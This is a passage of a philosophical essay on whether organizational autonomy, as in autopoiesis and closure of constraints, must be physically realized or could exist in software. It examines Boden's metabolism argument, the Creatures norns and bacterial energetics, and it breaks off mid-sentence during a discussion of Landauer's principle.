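# Whether organizational autonomy must be physically realized or could exist in software

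## What is organizational autonomy, and what would it mean for software to have it?

A system is organizationally autonomous when its own activity produces and maintains what that activity depends on. A living cell is the standard example. It builds the enzymes that run its chemistry, and that chemistry supplies the material and energy for building them. The idea developed in theoretical biology in the 1960s and 1970s to explain what sets organisms apart from machines, and it has since spread to the philosophy of mind, artificial life and arguments about artificial intelligence. There it raises a question that biologists could ignore, whether a system must maintain itself in matter and energy or a program could do so too. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, thought matter and energy were indispensable, and several theorists of biological autonomy agree. Functionalists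 disagree because they hold that a thing's pattern of causal relations makes it an instance of a kind, whatever its material, so a program with the right pattern might be organizationally autonomous.

### The circle inside a bacterium

Nearly every reaction in a bacterium relies on enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions enough to be useful to the cell. Without a membrane to hold them in, the enzymes would drift apart and the reactions would slow or stop. The membrane wears out, and the cell repairs it with molecules made by those reactions. All this takes energy, which the cell gets by breaking down food or absorbing light, using its enzymes and membrane. If the enzymes, the membrane or the energy supply fails, the other two soon fail as well.

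The parts are also unstable. Proteins break down on their own or lose their working shape when temperature or acidity changes, as Bich points out in *Biological Organization*, so the cell has to keep replacing them. A hammer can lie in a drawer for thirty years and still be a hammer, but an organism can't be stored this way. Even a bacterial spore, the closest case, shuts down its processes only partially.

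The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components meeting two conditions. The components must interact in ways that keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they must mark that network off as a unit in the space where they exist, as the membrane does for a cell. A car is not autopoietic because the processes that run in it don't make its parts, such as pistons. A factory makes them, through processes independent of the car's operation.

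Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization, the relations that define it as the kind of system it is, from its structure, the actual components and relations of a particular specimen. They write that the organization is "independent of the properties of its components which can be any", which strongly supports a functionalist reading. But they add in the same text that a concrete system needs components that exist in some definite space and have properties suited to generating the right relations. The definition does not settle whether a computer's memory counts as such a space. Much of the later dispute comes from the tension between these two claims. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, favour a demanding reading, on which autopoiesis necessarily involves both self-production and intrinsic instability.

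### Closure

Autopoiesis is a special case of organizational closure. A set of processes has organizational closure when each process depends on others in the set and contributes to others in the set. The definition does not require a boundary or membrane.

In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) use the name operational closure and describe how an investigator could find it. She intervenes on one process at a time and watches the rest. Some interventions only alter another process, as when turning a thermostat's dial makes the room warmer. Others stop it, as when unplugging the air conditioning ends the regulation of temperature. When an intervention stops another process, she draws an arrow to it from the process she disturbed. If she finds a group in which every process has an arrow coming from the group and an arrow going to the group, she has found closure. She chooses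 what to measure, but she does not decide whether the processes form a loop. In a cell, she would find an arrow from the membrane to the metabolic reactions and another from the reactions back to the membrane.

A system that is closed in this sense can still depend on things it doesn't produce, as plants depend on sunlight. Closure is also different from feedback, although writers often confuse the two. A thermostat uses feedback to regulate temperature, but it doesn't produce any of its own parts. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces eight versions of the notion, including the mathematical biologist Robert Rosen's closure to efficient causation, which requires a system to produce its own causes of production. The version philosophers of biology use most often is closure of constraints.

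### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, start from the problem that a system can be cyclic without being an organism. In the water cycle, for example, water evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea. To explain what this cycle lacks, they distinguish processes from constraints. Processes are the changes in which a system consumes, transforms or produces things. A constraint channels a process while staying unchanged itself.

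More exactly, suppose A turns into B. Something, C, is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ if two conditions hold:

- A turns into B differently under the influence of C than it would without it.
- Over the time τ, the features of C that make this difference stay the same.

An enzyme is a constraint because it makes a reaction run much faster and is back in its original state when the reaction is over. Blood vessels are also constraints, since they direct oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell and keep their shape while doing so. The time scale matters because nothing is a constraint forever. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds to its target during the reaction, and it decays over a much longer period. It acts as a constraint only at time scales between these two.

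Constraints decay, so something has to replace them. One constraint depends on another when the second channels the process that makes or repairs the first. For example, ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, assemble an enzyme by reading a strand of messenger RNA. The assembly uses up neither the ribosomes nor the strand, so the enzyme depends on both. A set of constraints is closed when each member depends directly on another member, each helps to generate another, and the set does not split into two separate closed sets.

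A drastically simplified cell gives a picture of three such constraints. Read each arrow as "channels the making or repair of":

ribosomes → enzymes → membrane → ribosomes

Ribosomes channel the assembly of enzymes, which channel the reactions that yield membrane molecules. The membrane keeps the ingredients concentrated enough for the cell to build new ribosomes. Montévil and Mossio's abstract diagram of such a loop has two further constraints at the edges, one that depends on the loop without helping to maintain it and one that helps to maintain the loop without depending on it. Both fall outside the system, however closely they are connected to it. A computer that runs a program looks very much like the second constraint.

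Montévil and Mossio argue that any closed set of constraints must also include some that act faster than the processes that renew them and some that act more slowly. For example, the body makes the enzyme alkaline phosphatase quickly, and the enzyme then governs the slow hardening of bone. The water cycle has no closure in this sense. Clouds and rivers turn into one another but do not constrain one another, and the sun and the shape of the ground, which do constrain the cycle, do not depend on the rain.

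Closure concerns what maintains a system's constraints, and a system that has it must still be open to matter and energy, because rebuilding a decayed constraint takes work and work takes a flow of energy. Montévil and Mossio draw here on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who noticed that energy, in turn, does useful work only when something constrains its release. Hot gas drives a piston because the cylinder stops it from expanding in every other direction. An engineer supplies the cylinder, whereas a cell uses the work that its constraints make possible to rebuild those constraints.

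### Precariousness

Di Paolo and Thompson think that closure alone is still too easy to achieve. Their counterexample is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of its neighbours. Once the grid settles, each cell stays as it is because its neighbours stay as they are, so the dependences form a closed but trivial network.

Di Paolo and Thompson add precariousness to closure and define autonomy as the two together. A process in a closed network is precarious if it would stop or run down without support from the rest of the network. This is stricter than dependence, because a process can have more than one support. A process that outside support alone could keep going is not precarious, even if the network also supports it.

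Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, examine how precarious a pattern inside a computer can be. Their example is a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, which they say differ in how much of the system is built into its definition and how much emerges and falls apart without upkeep. A glider can break up in a collision, but the grid and the update rule cannot, because the modeller stipulated them.

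### Simulating and realizing

Functionalism is most familiar as a view about minds, but it extends naturally to life. Bedau writes in *Artificial Life* that the main motive for this extension is that molecules constantly pass through an organism, so life looks more like a process than a kind of stuff, and a process might run in other media. Weak artificial life is the thesis that computer models help people understand living things, while strong artificial life is the thesis that something inside a running program could literally be alive.

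The standard objection is that strong artificial life confuses a simulation, which represents a process, with a realization, which is an instance of it. A simulated hurricane, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. Bedau replies that a running program is itself a physical process that consumes physical resources, and that some programs do not represent anything in particular. Tierra is a system in which small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. It does not model a particular real ecosystem, but its programs actually copy themselves and evolve by natural selection.

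That seems right about copying and evolving, but it does not follow for self-maintenance. The two sides disagree about whether a pattern in a computer can really maintain itself, as it can really evolve, or can only simulate doing so, as it can only simulate rain.

### Three claims about physical realization

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between three claims of very different strength.

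The *existence claim*, which nobody denies, is that an autonomous system must exist physically. Code maintains nothing unless a machine runs it, and running code is a pattern of voltages in a chip. So software autonomy can't be ruled out just because programs are abstract, or established just because running programs are physical.

The *material claim* is that the processes forming the closed loop must themselves be material and energetic. The loop has to include making, repairing and powering physical parts, so merely running on hardware is not enough. Boden defended a version of this claim using a strong sense of metabolism, which covers building and maintaining a body as well as fuelling behaviour. Di Paolo and Thompson lean towards the same view. They regard precariousness as an unavoidable aspect of materiality, which a decay function in a model can only approximate, and they tentatively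 suggest that a full model of autonomy may have to be a material system. In *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) argue instead that a physically built Turing machine, a basic computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can already meet the criterion of operational closure, and they briefly suggest that someone could design a precarious one.

The *biochemical claim*, which is much stronger, is that the processes must be those of biochemistry. A colony of robots that mined ore, smelted it, made replacements for its own worn parts and built its own power stations would qualify under the material claim but not under the biochemical one. Few of the theorists discussed so far commit themselves to anything so strict. Maturana and Varela assume an organization common to all living systems whatever their components, and Di Paolo and Thompson allow that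 a body may include more than its biochemical processes. Every organism examined so far runs on carbon chemistry, but they all share an ancestry, so they are close to being a single case.

The material claim is therefore the one still in dispute. It does not follow from the existence claim, and it could be true even if the biochemical claim is false.

### Life, autonomy, agency and consciousness

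Organizational autonomy is also easily confused with related concepts such as life. Bedau reports three leading accounts of life, which treat it as a loose cluster of properties, as metabolism, or as evolution. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who held the evolutionary view, counted any population with multiplication, heredity and variation as alive. Self-copying programs might meet this definition while depending on engineers for every repair, so life in this sense would not imply autonomy. Conversely, Montévil and Mossio say that a system with closure need not be an organism.

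Engineers also call a vehicle or a program autonomous when it works without supervision. In *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) study self-determination, meaning that causes of a system's actions arise within it, and deliberately set self-maintenance aside. An AI system could be autonomous in either sense without maintaining anything it runs on. Current language models equipped with memory and tools adapt and act in loops, but Rubin and colleagues argue that these loops do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible.

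The term "agency" also has different meanings. Many philosophers tie it to acting for reasons, with beliefs and desires causing the action. Theorists of biological autonomy tie it to managing exchanges with the surroundings in ways that help keep the system going, so they count a bacterium swimming towards sugar as an agent. On their account agency requires closure as well as this management of exchanges, so an ecosystem might turn out to be closed without being an agent.

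None of the definitions above refers to conscious experience. A bacterium satisfies all of them, and few people think it feels anything. Some theorists in the enactive school, to which Di Paolo and Thompson belong, think the body's regulation of its own life is part of what makes experience possible. That claim needs a separate argument, and showing that a program is or is not self-maintaining would not provide one.

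### The closure check

To apply these definitions to a candidate system, we can ask what it depends on, which of those things it produces or repairs, and which of them would decay without its activity.

| Candidate | What it depends on | What it produces or repairs | What would decay without its activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Enzymes, ribosomes, membrane, energy-carrying molecules; also food, water and a tolerable temperature | Enzymes, ribosomes, membrane, energy-carrying molecules | Everything in the previous column |
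| Candle flame | Heat, wax vapour, a draught of oxygen; also solid wax, a wick and the surrounding air | Heat, wax vapour, the draught | Heat, vapour and draught, almost at once |
| Ordinary program on a server | Stored code, processor, memory, operating system, electricity, technicians; also its working data | Its working data, perhaps some log files | At most the working data; code and machine last without it |

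The bacterium clearly qualifies as organizationally autonomous. Getting all its food from outside makes it an open system, but it still makes the parts that turn that food into more bacterium.

The flame is a difficult case. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) accept that it has a minimal kind of organizational closure, since it keeps the temperature above the point of combustion, vaporizes wax, and sets up air currents that pull in oxygen and carry off waste. But they argue that it lacks differentiation. A cell produces distinct structures that contribute in distinct ways, such as the membrane, which holds concentrations steady, and DNA, which serves as a template for proteins. In a flame, everything converges on one overall pattern. This distinction may not be firm, since one could treat the air current as one part of the flame and the hot zone as another. Bedau cites the flame as something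 that metabolizes but is plainly not alive. Answering yes to the three questions is therefore weak evidence of anything interesting. It matters how many of its conditions a system maintains, and by how many different means.

The last column shows why an ordinary program is not organizationally autonomous. When the program stops, its code stays on the disk and the processor is unharmed. Montévil and Mossio note that a computer's components do not disintegrate even when someone takes the machine apart.

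A harder case is two monitoring programs that watch each other, each restarting the other after a crash. Neither needs the other from one second to the next, but each does over months, much as a working enzyme depends on ribosomes for its eventual replacement. A defender of software autonomy can argue that this loop is closed, and that its reliance on the server is no worse than a plant's reliance on the sun. The critic's best answer is that the sun does not carry out the plant's repairs. When one monitor restarts the other, the operating system creates the new process and the processor executes it. The restart also requires an intact copy of the code on disk, which neither program does anything to preserve.

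## Why did Boden argue that metabolism rules out life in software?

Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, points out that there is no agreed definition of life, but that people who try to define it usually mention the same properties: self-organization, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. Many biologists would add evolution. Nearly all of these look abstract. Reproduction, for example, can be described as self-copying without mentioning what the copies are made of. Believers in strong artificial life rely on this, because a program might meet any criterion that leaves matter out. Metabolism is the obvious exception, so Boden asks what it is and whether anything could live without it.

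She concludes that nothing could, and that strong artificial life is impossible. A shorter journal version, Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), draws the same conclusion, as does her *Alien life* (2003), which applies the argument to recognizing life on other planets. In numbered steps it runs as follows:

1. Everything alive metabolizes.
2. The metabolism that life requires is metabolism in the strong sense: the autonomous use and budgeting of matter and energy to build and maintain a body as well as to power behaviour.
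3. Whatever metabolizes in this sense has a material body that it builds and maintains through real exchanges of energy with its surroundings.
4. A creature that exists only in a running program has no such body.
5. So no such creature metabolizes in the strong sense.
6. So no such creature is alive.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a believer in strong artificial life has to reject one of them. Premise 3 only spells out the definition in premise 2. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because "metabolism" has weaker meanings under which the argument would fail. Boden defends this premise by first considering two of those meanings.

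### Depending on energy

In the weakest sense, metabolism means needing energy to exist and persist. Virtual creatures and robots easily meet this condition. Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial life research, and Tom Ray, who wrote Tierra, point out that computers are physical and need power. If the power is cut, the creatures vanish along with their world, and on this reading they would have lived and then died.

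Boden thinks that people normally mean more by "metabolism" than dependence on energy. An active volcano needs huge amounts of energy to exist, but it doesn't collect, store or spend that energy except in a weakly metaphorical sense. She denies that volcanoes metabolize even in the weakest sense, though it is hard to see why they wouldn't. Her definition refers to what a *living* thing needs in order to persist, which excludes volcanoes only if we already know which things are alive. This problem still helps her case, because if dependence on energy alone lets in volcanoes, it is a poor criterion of life, and software's meeting it proves little.

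### Packets of energy

On a stronger reading of metabolism, each creature has its own finite supply of energy, which it uses for its behaviour. If the supply runs out and the creature can't renew it, the creature dies.

Many artificial life programs give their simulated animals energy levels that rise when they eat or rest and fall when they look for food, fight or mate. Some programs divide the supply between drives, so an animal may have energy to mate when it has none to fight. But these levels are only numbers. A programmer could raise an animal's energy from 10 to 1,000 without putting any more electricity into the machine. Boden counts such energy levels as simulations, so virtual creatures fail this test.

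Boden accepts that robots broadly like Grey Walter's mechanical "tortoises" would count as alive if metabolism meant only storing and using one's own energy. Walter, a neurophysiologist, built two of them, Elmer and Elsie, around 1950. They moved around the floor on electric power and every so often stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. The charge was a real store of energy, and it belonged to the individual tortoise.

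She rejects this meaning too, because it takes the body for granted. A tortoise used its charge to move about and none of it to repair its motor. Biologists can't ignore the body, because one of the main things they want to explain is how living bodies come into existence and last until death.

### Building a body

Metabolism in the strong sense includes building and maintaining the body. An organism needs matter to make its body and energy to organize that matter into something that lasts while conditions around it change. In doing this, it also keeps its own matter distinct from everything else.

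Boden derives several further requirements from this one. An organism can't create matter from nothing, so it has to synthesize new molecules. Like every physical thing, it tends towards disorder, so it has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. The simplest conceivable organism would take energy directly from the environment whenever it needed it, and a shortage would threaten it as a power cut threatens a computer. An organism that could store even a small surplus would be much fitter.

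To store energy, the organism must convert what it collects into substances that it can keep, then break them down when it needs the energy. It also needs a common energy currency that can power many different processes. Life on Earth uses only three such currencies, one of which is the molecule ATP. All this activity probably produces waste, which the organism must neutralize or excrete. Building up and breaking down must therefore stay in balance, and Boden thinks that only a complex biochemistry can achieve this.

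By this standard, a program running on mains electricity does not metabolize, because it does not collect, convert or store energy itself. A programmer can assign notional parcels of computer power to different functions within the program, but Boden calls such arrangements "pale simulations of the real thing".

However, Boden's point about storage shows only that organisms with reserves would do better than those without them, not that metabolism requires reserves. She herself describes an organism without reserves as the simplest conceivable living thing. An ordinary laptop also has much of what she finds missing when a computer is simply plugged in. Its battery stores energy, its circuits convert current from the mains, and its software budgets the charge by dimming the screen when the battery runs low. The parcels of computer power need not be notional either, since giving a program more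 processor time usually makes the machine use more electricity. Still, nobody thinks these features bring a laptop close to being alive, because it uses none of its energy to make or repair its own parts.

### The norns

Boden's main test case is Creatures, a 1990s computer game whose players hatch and raise animals called norns. A player teaches the norns simple words, rewards them with tickles, punishes them with slaps, steers them away from poison, protects them from predators called grendels, and breeds them. Each norn's genes determine its appearance, its body chemistry and the starting state of its brain, which has 1,000 artificial neurons with 5,000 connections.

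Boden is interested in the game's chemistry because it makes the game a model of metabolism as well as of behaviour. The game contains 255 "chemicals", which can be present in different concentrations but don't represent particular real molecules. Rules make the chemicals fuse, change into one another, decay, or speed up other reactions. The designers combined these reactions into loops that model glucose metabolism, poisoning, the production of antibodies and the effects of reward on learning. Steve Grand, the game's main designer, regarded the norns as primitive forms of life.

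Boden denies that norns have a metabolism. "There is no actual glucose, and no actual metabolism," she writes, and adds that the game is not even a plausible simulation of real molecular processes. Strictly speaking, words like "eat", "food" and "hungry" need inverted commas when applied to norns. But she makes an exception for "learn", because norns really do change their behaviour as a result of their individual histories.

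That exception matters more than she allows, because it means that some properties can exist in software while others cannot. This is probably because learning is a pattern of change in behaviour, regardless of what shows it, whereas eating involves taking in matter. A functionalist can accept this and say that self-maintenance is like learning, but Boden has to say that it is like eating.

The norns can't settle this disagreement, because they don't maintain even their own pattern of organization. Their chemistry affects their behaviour and the connections in their brains, but it doesn't produce the neurons or the rules by which the chemicals react, which the designers supplied. A functionalist could therefore consistently deny that norns are alive.

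### Which part of the definition excludes software?

The strong sense combines three requirements: real matter and energy, budgeting, and self-production. They can come apart, as these cases show.

| Case | Uses real matter and energy for the task | Stores or budgets energy | Produces its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop that manages its battery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | Yes | Yes, by recharging | No |
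| Simplest conceivable organism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norn | No | Only in simulation | No |
| Simulated cell that repairs its membrane | No | No | Yes, within the model |

Budgeting energy matters least, because the laptop does it but isn't alive, and the simplest conceivable organism would live without doing it. Real matter and energy are not enough either, since the laptop and the tortoise have both. Self-production distinguishes the organism from these machines.

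The simulated cell is the hard case. Boden describes a 1977 computer model by the systems theorist Milan Zeleny in which a membrane forms and repairs itself when it breaks. She accepts that the model is an autopoietic system but denies that it is alive, because its self-production doesn't take place in physical space, a condition she shares with Maturana and Varela. Only the requirement of matter rules out the model, and this is the one case in the table on which she and a functionalist have to disagree.

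Boden requires a living system to make the material thing that it consists of. A cardiac pacemaker may keep a person's whole metabolism going, but by her criterion it is not part of the body, because the metabolism didn't build it and doesn't maintain it. The right chemistry isn't enough either, since she notes that few people would call a metabolic network alive if it were running in a test tube.

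Boden does not require metabolism to be continuous. If biochemists found that metabolism in a frozen spore stops entirely, she would say that the spore was in suspended animation, provided its metabolism could start again. She therefore can't deny that a program is alive merely because someone can pause and restart it.

### Could a virtual creature have a body?

The philosopher Eric Olson gives a reason to hesitate over premise 4, that creatures in software have no bodies, even though it looks obvious. In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (1997), he asks what sort of thing a computer-generated organism would be. He first considers the idea that it would be a pattern of pure information. But living things grow, change and die, and patterns don't. Only the particular things that have a pattern can change. An elephant, for example, is the five-ton animal that eats vegetation,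 not the pattern it has.

Olson thinks the most defensible view is that a computer-generated organism would be a material object made of some of the computer's metal and silicon. Chemical metabolism unifies lifeless atoms into a bacterium, and an electronic process of similar structure and complexity might unify parts of a computer. When the program stopped, the organism would die and leave "a wiry corpse". If the organism were instead the electronic process itself, an elephant's metabolism, which is a process at least as complex, ought to count as an organism too, and there would be two elephants wherever we thought there was one.

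Olson calls this a bold hypothesis and does not claim that it is true. But if it were, a virtual creature would be as material as a tortoise, and Boden could not exclude it for lack of matter. She would have to argue instead that it does not produce itself. She can do so, because she grants that virtual creatures exist physically in the computer's electronics and denies only that they have bodies, by which she means something that metabolism creates and maintains. Current running through a chip doesn't manufacture the chip, so an organism of the kind Olson imagines could spread into more of the hardware but couldn't make any.

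Boden's best point against existing software, then, is that programs don't produce the matter they consist of. This supports the material claim, that the processes in the loop must make, repair and power physical parts, but not the biochemical claim, though she sometimes writes as if it supported both. Boden says that strong metabolism must involve interlocking biochemical processes, yet she allows that the biochemistry might be exotic and need not use carbon. She also excludes robots only "as currently envisaged". The summaries of the 1999 and 2003 papers exclude living non-biochemical robots without that qualification.

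A robot colony that smelted ore and replaced its own worn parts would meet Boden's material requirement but not her biochemical one. She requires biochemistry because bodies decay and organisms must make new materials, store energy and deal with waste. The colony would face the same problems, and if it solved them by other means, her definition would give no good reason to exclude it.

### Dropping metabolism from the list

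Boden herself notes that someone could accept all of this and still ask why life needs metabolism. Lists of the properties of life can change. Many biologists want to add evolution, although it is odd to say that an oak is alive only because it belongs to an evolving population. Langton hoped to add a statistical measure of order and novelty. If scientists can add properties, perhaps they can also remove metabolism, treating it as a universal feature of life on Earth that life elsewhere might lack.

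Boden replies that a change to the list needs a reason. Biologists have one in the case of evolution, because it explains so much. They have no such reason to remove metabolism, and advances in biochemistry have strengthened the everyday belief that metabolism is crucial. The only motive she can find for removing it is functionalism about life, which she calls "question-begging" because it assumes from the start that matter is irrelevant. She also calls it an "angels-on-pinheads" view, a reference to Hilary Putnam's original definition of functionalism about the mind, which squads of angels could in principle satisfy by jumping on and off immaterial pinheads.

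Boden's appeal to angels is unfair to her opponent. As she presents the objection, her opponent agrees that every living thing must be physical and denies only that it must metabolize. Someone who holds that a running program is alive because of what its physical states do need not believe that life could exist without matter.

Boden's opponent can also turn the charge of begging the question back on her. She chose the strong sense of metabolism because it is the one biologists use, but biologists formed that concept by studying organisms made of chemicals. The fact that it excludes software therefore can't show that software isn't alive. Biochemistry has found metabolism to be central to every known organism, but that doesn't help her case. Evolution is just as universal, and Boden points out that someone could admit this while denying that evolution is part of what "life" *means*. Her opponent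 could say the same about metabolism.

Boden can still appeal to the burden of proof. Most people already think of metabolism, but not evolution, as part of life, so anyone who wants to revise the concept has to show what the revision would achieve. This is reasonable, but it makes her conclusion depend on how useful a revised concept might be. Scientists could find that a single theory covers cells and some self-maintaining programs equally well. They would then have the kind of explanatory reason that she accepts in the case of evolution.

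So the charge succeeds in part against both sides, since a functionalist who simply declares matter irrelevant has assumed the conclusion, and so has anyone who treats the biologists' definition as final. Boden establishes only that if life requires metabolism in the strong sense, nothing that exists purely in software is alive.

### From life to autonomy

Boden lists autonomy and metabolism as separate properties of life and is willing to grant the first without the second, so the conditional is not yet a claim about organizational autonomy. She writes that robots that react directly to their surroundings are "in a significant sense autonomous", especially if their designs evolved automatically over thousands of generations. She calls them embedded in the world but not embodied, because although they use real energy and have physical parts, no metabolism builds or maintains those parts.

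An earlier report explains what she means by autonomy here. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, starts from two intuitions that pull in opposite directions. A creature seems less autonomous if its surroundings dictate what it does, but it also seems like a puppet if it blindly follows a plan that someone installed in it. She reconciles them by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, with three dimensions:

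- how far inner mechanisms shaped by the creature's past, and not just its present surroundings, determine its response;
- how far the creature generated those mechanisms itself instead of having them imposed from outside;
- how far it can reflect on the mechanisms or selectively change them.

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* labels these dimensions self-determination, self-generation and self-modification. None of them requires metabolism, not even self-generation, which here refers to the control of behaviour. Boden describes an experiment in which researchers evolved simulated insect-like robots with small neural networks for brains. When the robots' task didn't require whiskers, the network could lose its links to them, and the eyes could take over the spare units. Nobody designed that arrangement in advance, so the robots gained some autonomy in her sense,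 although they existed only in a simulation. For conscious reflection, Boden thinks that traditional symbolic AI, which is plain software, offers a more helpful model than artificial insects do.

She returned to the subject in *Autonomy: What is it?*, her 2008 editorial for a special issue of *BioSystems*. According to Baxter's summary in *What is autonomy?* (2008), the editorial begins with autonomy as self-determination, keeps the same three dimensions and again treats autonomy as a sliding scale. It discusses self-organization more, meaning the spontaneous appearance of order, or its later maintenance, in a system whose parts depend on one another. That brings it closer to organizational autonomy. But in Baxter's account, the editorial reaches no fixed definition and does not include metabolism among its conditions.

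In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns how flexibly and reliably a system acts, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns whether it produces and maintains its own identity. Boden's robots are autonomous in the behavioural sense, whereas organizational autonomy is constitutive, so these robots don't show that Boden thought software could be organizationally autonomous.

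Boden's conclusion about life rules out organizational autonomy in software only if everything organizationally autonomous is alive. Otherwise, a program might maintain itself without being alive. Boden doesn't argue for this premise in her paper, and others reject it. Froese and colleagues object to restricting autonomy to living things because researchers also want to apply the word to some artificial and social systems. That is a weak reason by itself, since wanting to call a company autonomous doesn't show that it maintains itself. But they also report that Varela deliberately widened the definition of autonomy in 1979 so that autopoiesis became one case of it, and that his wider definition does not imply physical synthesis or destruction.

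A critic of software autonomy could also object, without appealing to life, that programs don't maintain their hardware. A bacterium doesn't maintain its pond either, so the critic has to show that hardware is more than part of a program's surroundings. Drawing on Boden's account of the body, the critic could argue that a running program consists of physical states of the hardware, much as a bacterium consists of molecules, and that no bacterium gets its body ready-made from outside. The functionalist will reply that a program only has to maintain the pattern of those states, and that the chip is part of its surroundings, as the pond is for the bacterium.

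## Do theories of biological autonomy show that closure needs matter and energy?

Theorists of biological autonomy give several reasons why a self-maintaining system must maintain its own physical parts, and most of these reasons don't depend on how "life" is defined. If they are right, a program can't be self-maintaining unless it maintains the chip it runs on, even though a bacterium doesn't have to maintain its pond.

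### Autopoiesis in other spaces

Maturana and Varela equated living systems with autopoietic systems in physical space. Their definition of autopoiesis allows other spaces, so a network that produced itself in one of those would be autopoietic without being alive. Boden treats Zeleny's model membrane this way. The physical-space condition therefore limits what counts as living but leaves open whether closure could occur in a computer's memory.

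Bich and Arnellos conclude that different kinds of components could realize the same organization, "yet not any components", so it doesn't follow that the organization could be realized in any space. Maturana and Varela's remark that the components of a system "can be any" seems to allow software, but Bich and Arnellos quote a more careful version from 1973, in which the only irrelevant properties are those that play no part in the interactions and transformations that make up the system. An enzyme's colour may be irrelevant, but its ability to bind to other molecules and change them is not. Bich and Arnellos also admit that the original theory left unspecified what physical properties an actual autopoietic system would need.

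### Work and constraints

In *A Universal Definition of Life*, Ruiz-Mirazo, Peretó and Moreno (2004) criticize Maturana and Varela's account for giving thermodynamics no role. They describe basic autonomy, which they think chemical systems must have reached before life began. A system with basic autonomy builds and rebuilds its own parts, but it has no genes and can evolve only within limits, so by their definition it is not yet alive. Their argument about what autonomy requires is therefore separate from their definition of life.

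Exergonic processes, such as breaking down sugar, release usable energy and can proceed on their own. Endergonic processes, such as assembling a protein, need an input of energy. A system that builds its own parts has to couple the two, so that energy released by exergonic processes drives the endergonic ones.

Coupling requires constraints, which take work to build. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) follow Kauffman in describing a "work-constraint cycle", which an autonomous system has to complete for itself.

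Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues think that the smallest set of parts that could do this is a membrane, some catalysts and at least two energy currencies. One currency has to dissolve in water, like ATP. The other is a difference in the concentration of charged particles, such as protons, between the two sides of the membrane. In a present-day bacterium that lives by respiration, the cycle runs roughly as follows:

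1. Catalysts in the membrane use energy from food to pump protons out of the cell.
2. The membrane stops the protons from leaking straight back, so they build up outside, like water behind a dam.
3. The protons flow back in through another catalyst, ATP synthase, which uses the flow to make ATP.
4. ATP pays for joining amino acids into new catalysts and for making new membrane molecules.
5. These replace the catalysts and membrane molecules that have decayed, so the pumping can continue.

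If the membrane leaks, the energy from food escapes as heat at step 2. Without catalysts, the reactions are too slow and too poorly coordinated to support one another. The membrane also holds in dissolved molecules that draw water into the cell, which would burst if it didn't use energy to move ions across the membrane.

This argument is convincing about physical constraints. They decay, replacing them takes work, and work takes further constraints, so a system that maintains all the physical constraints it relies on must capture and channel energy for itself. But the argument doesn't show that every closed set must consist of such constraints. A routine in a computer's memory affects what happens to the data while staying unchanged itself, which is all that Montévil and Mossio require of a constraint. If two routines each rewrite the other when it gets corrupted, a functionalist can say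 that the loop is closed and that the routines direct the physical work done by the power supply and circuits.

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues give a reason to discount such a loop. They compare organisms with simpler patterns such as convection cells, the rolling currents that form in an evenly heated pan of liquid. The currents help sustain themselves, but the flow of energy is controlled by the pan and burner, which they did nothing to produce. An organism, however, produces much of the equipment that controls its energy flow. A running program is like the convection cells in this respect, because factories made its power supply, voltage regulators and clock.

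So ordinary software lacks basic autonomy. It might still have closure, a weaker condition, with the whole computer as a constraint outside the loop. Moreno and his colleagues would reply that this leaves too much outside. Their objection is reasonable, but it concerns how much a system maintains, and the definition of closure doesn't set a minimum.

Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues also claim that only a chemical system could maintain itself in a significant sense, because only chemistry offers a wide enough variety of constraints. Their defence of this claim, which they call "very condensed", is plausible when it contrasts chemistry with systems whose parts merely change position. But it gives no reason to exclude software, in which one part can control another in a huge variety of ways. They object to computer models for a different reason, which is that such models tend to ignore matter and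 energy. They are more cautious about robots, writing that self-construction is "rather difficult – if not impossible" outside chemistry. This doesn't rule out the robot colony that smelts its own ore, so closure could need matter and energy without needing biochemistry.

### What the energy pays for

Rounded textbook figures for the gut bacterium *E. coli* illustrate the contrast with a server. Its ATP synthase contains about 4,900 amino acids. Adding one amino acid to a protein uses roughly 4 molecules of ATP, so assembling the synthase uses about 20,000. A working synthase makes on the order of 100 molecules of ATP a second, so it replaces the ATP used in its own assembly in about 200 seconds. Making the amino acids from sugar would raise the total several times over, but the synthase could still make that much ATP well within a day. After that, its output helps to build and run the rest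 of the cell, including the pumps that drive the synthase and the next synthase.

A program that accounts for 100 watts of a server's power use consumes 360,000 joules in an hour, far more than any bacterium does. If it searches for prime numbers for one hour and shuffles random digits at the same load for the next, the electricity arrives in both hours, because nothing the program computes affects the supply. None of the energy goes into making or repairing a power supply, a processor or a cable.

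A defender of software autonomy might answer that computation is a thermodynamic process too, and can point to a law that says so. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is

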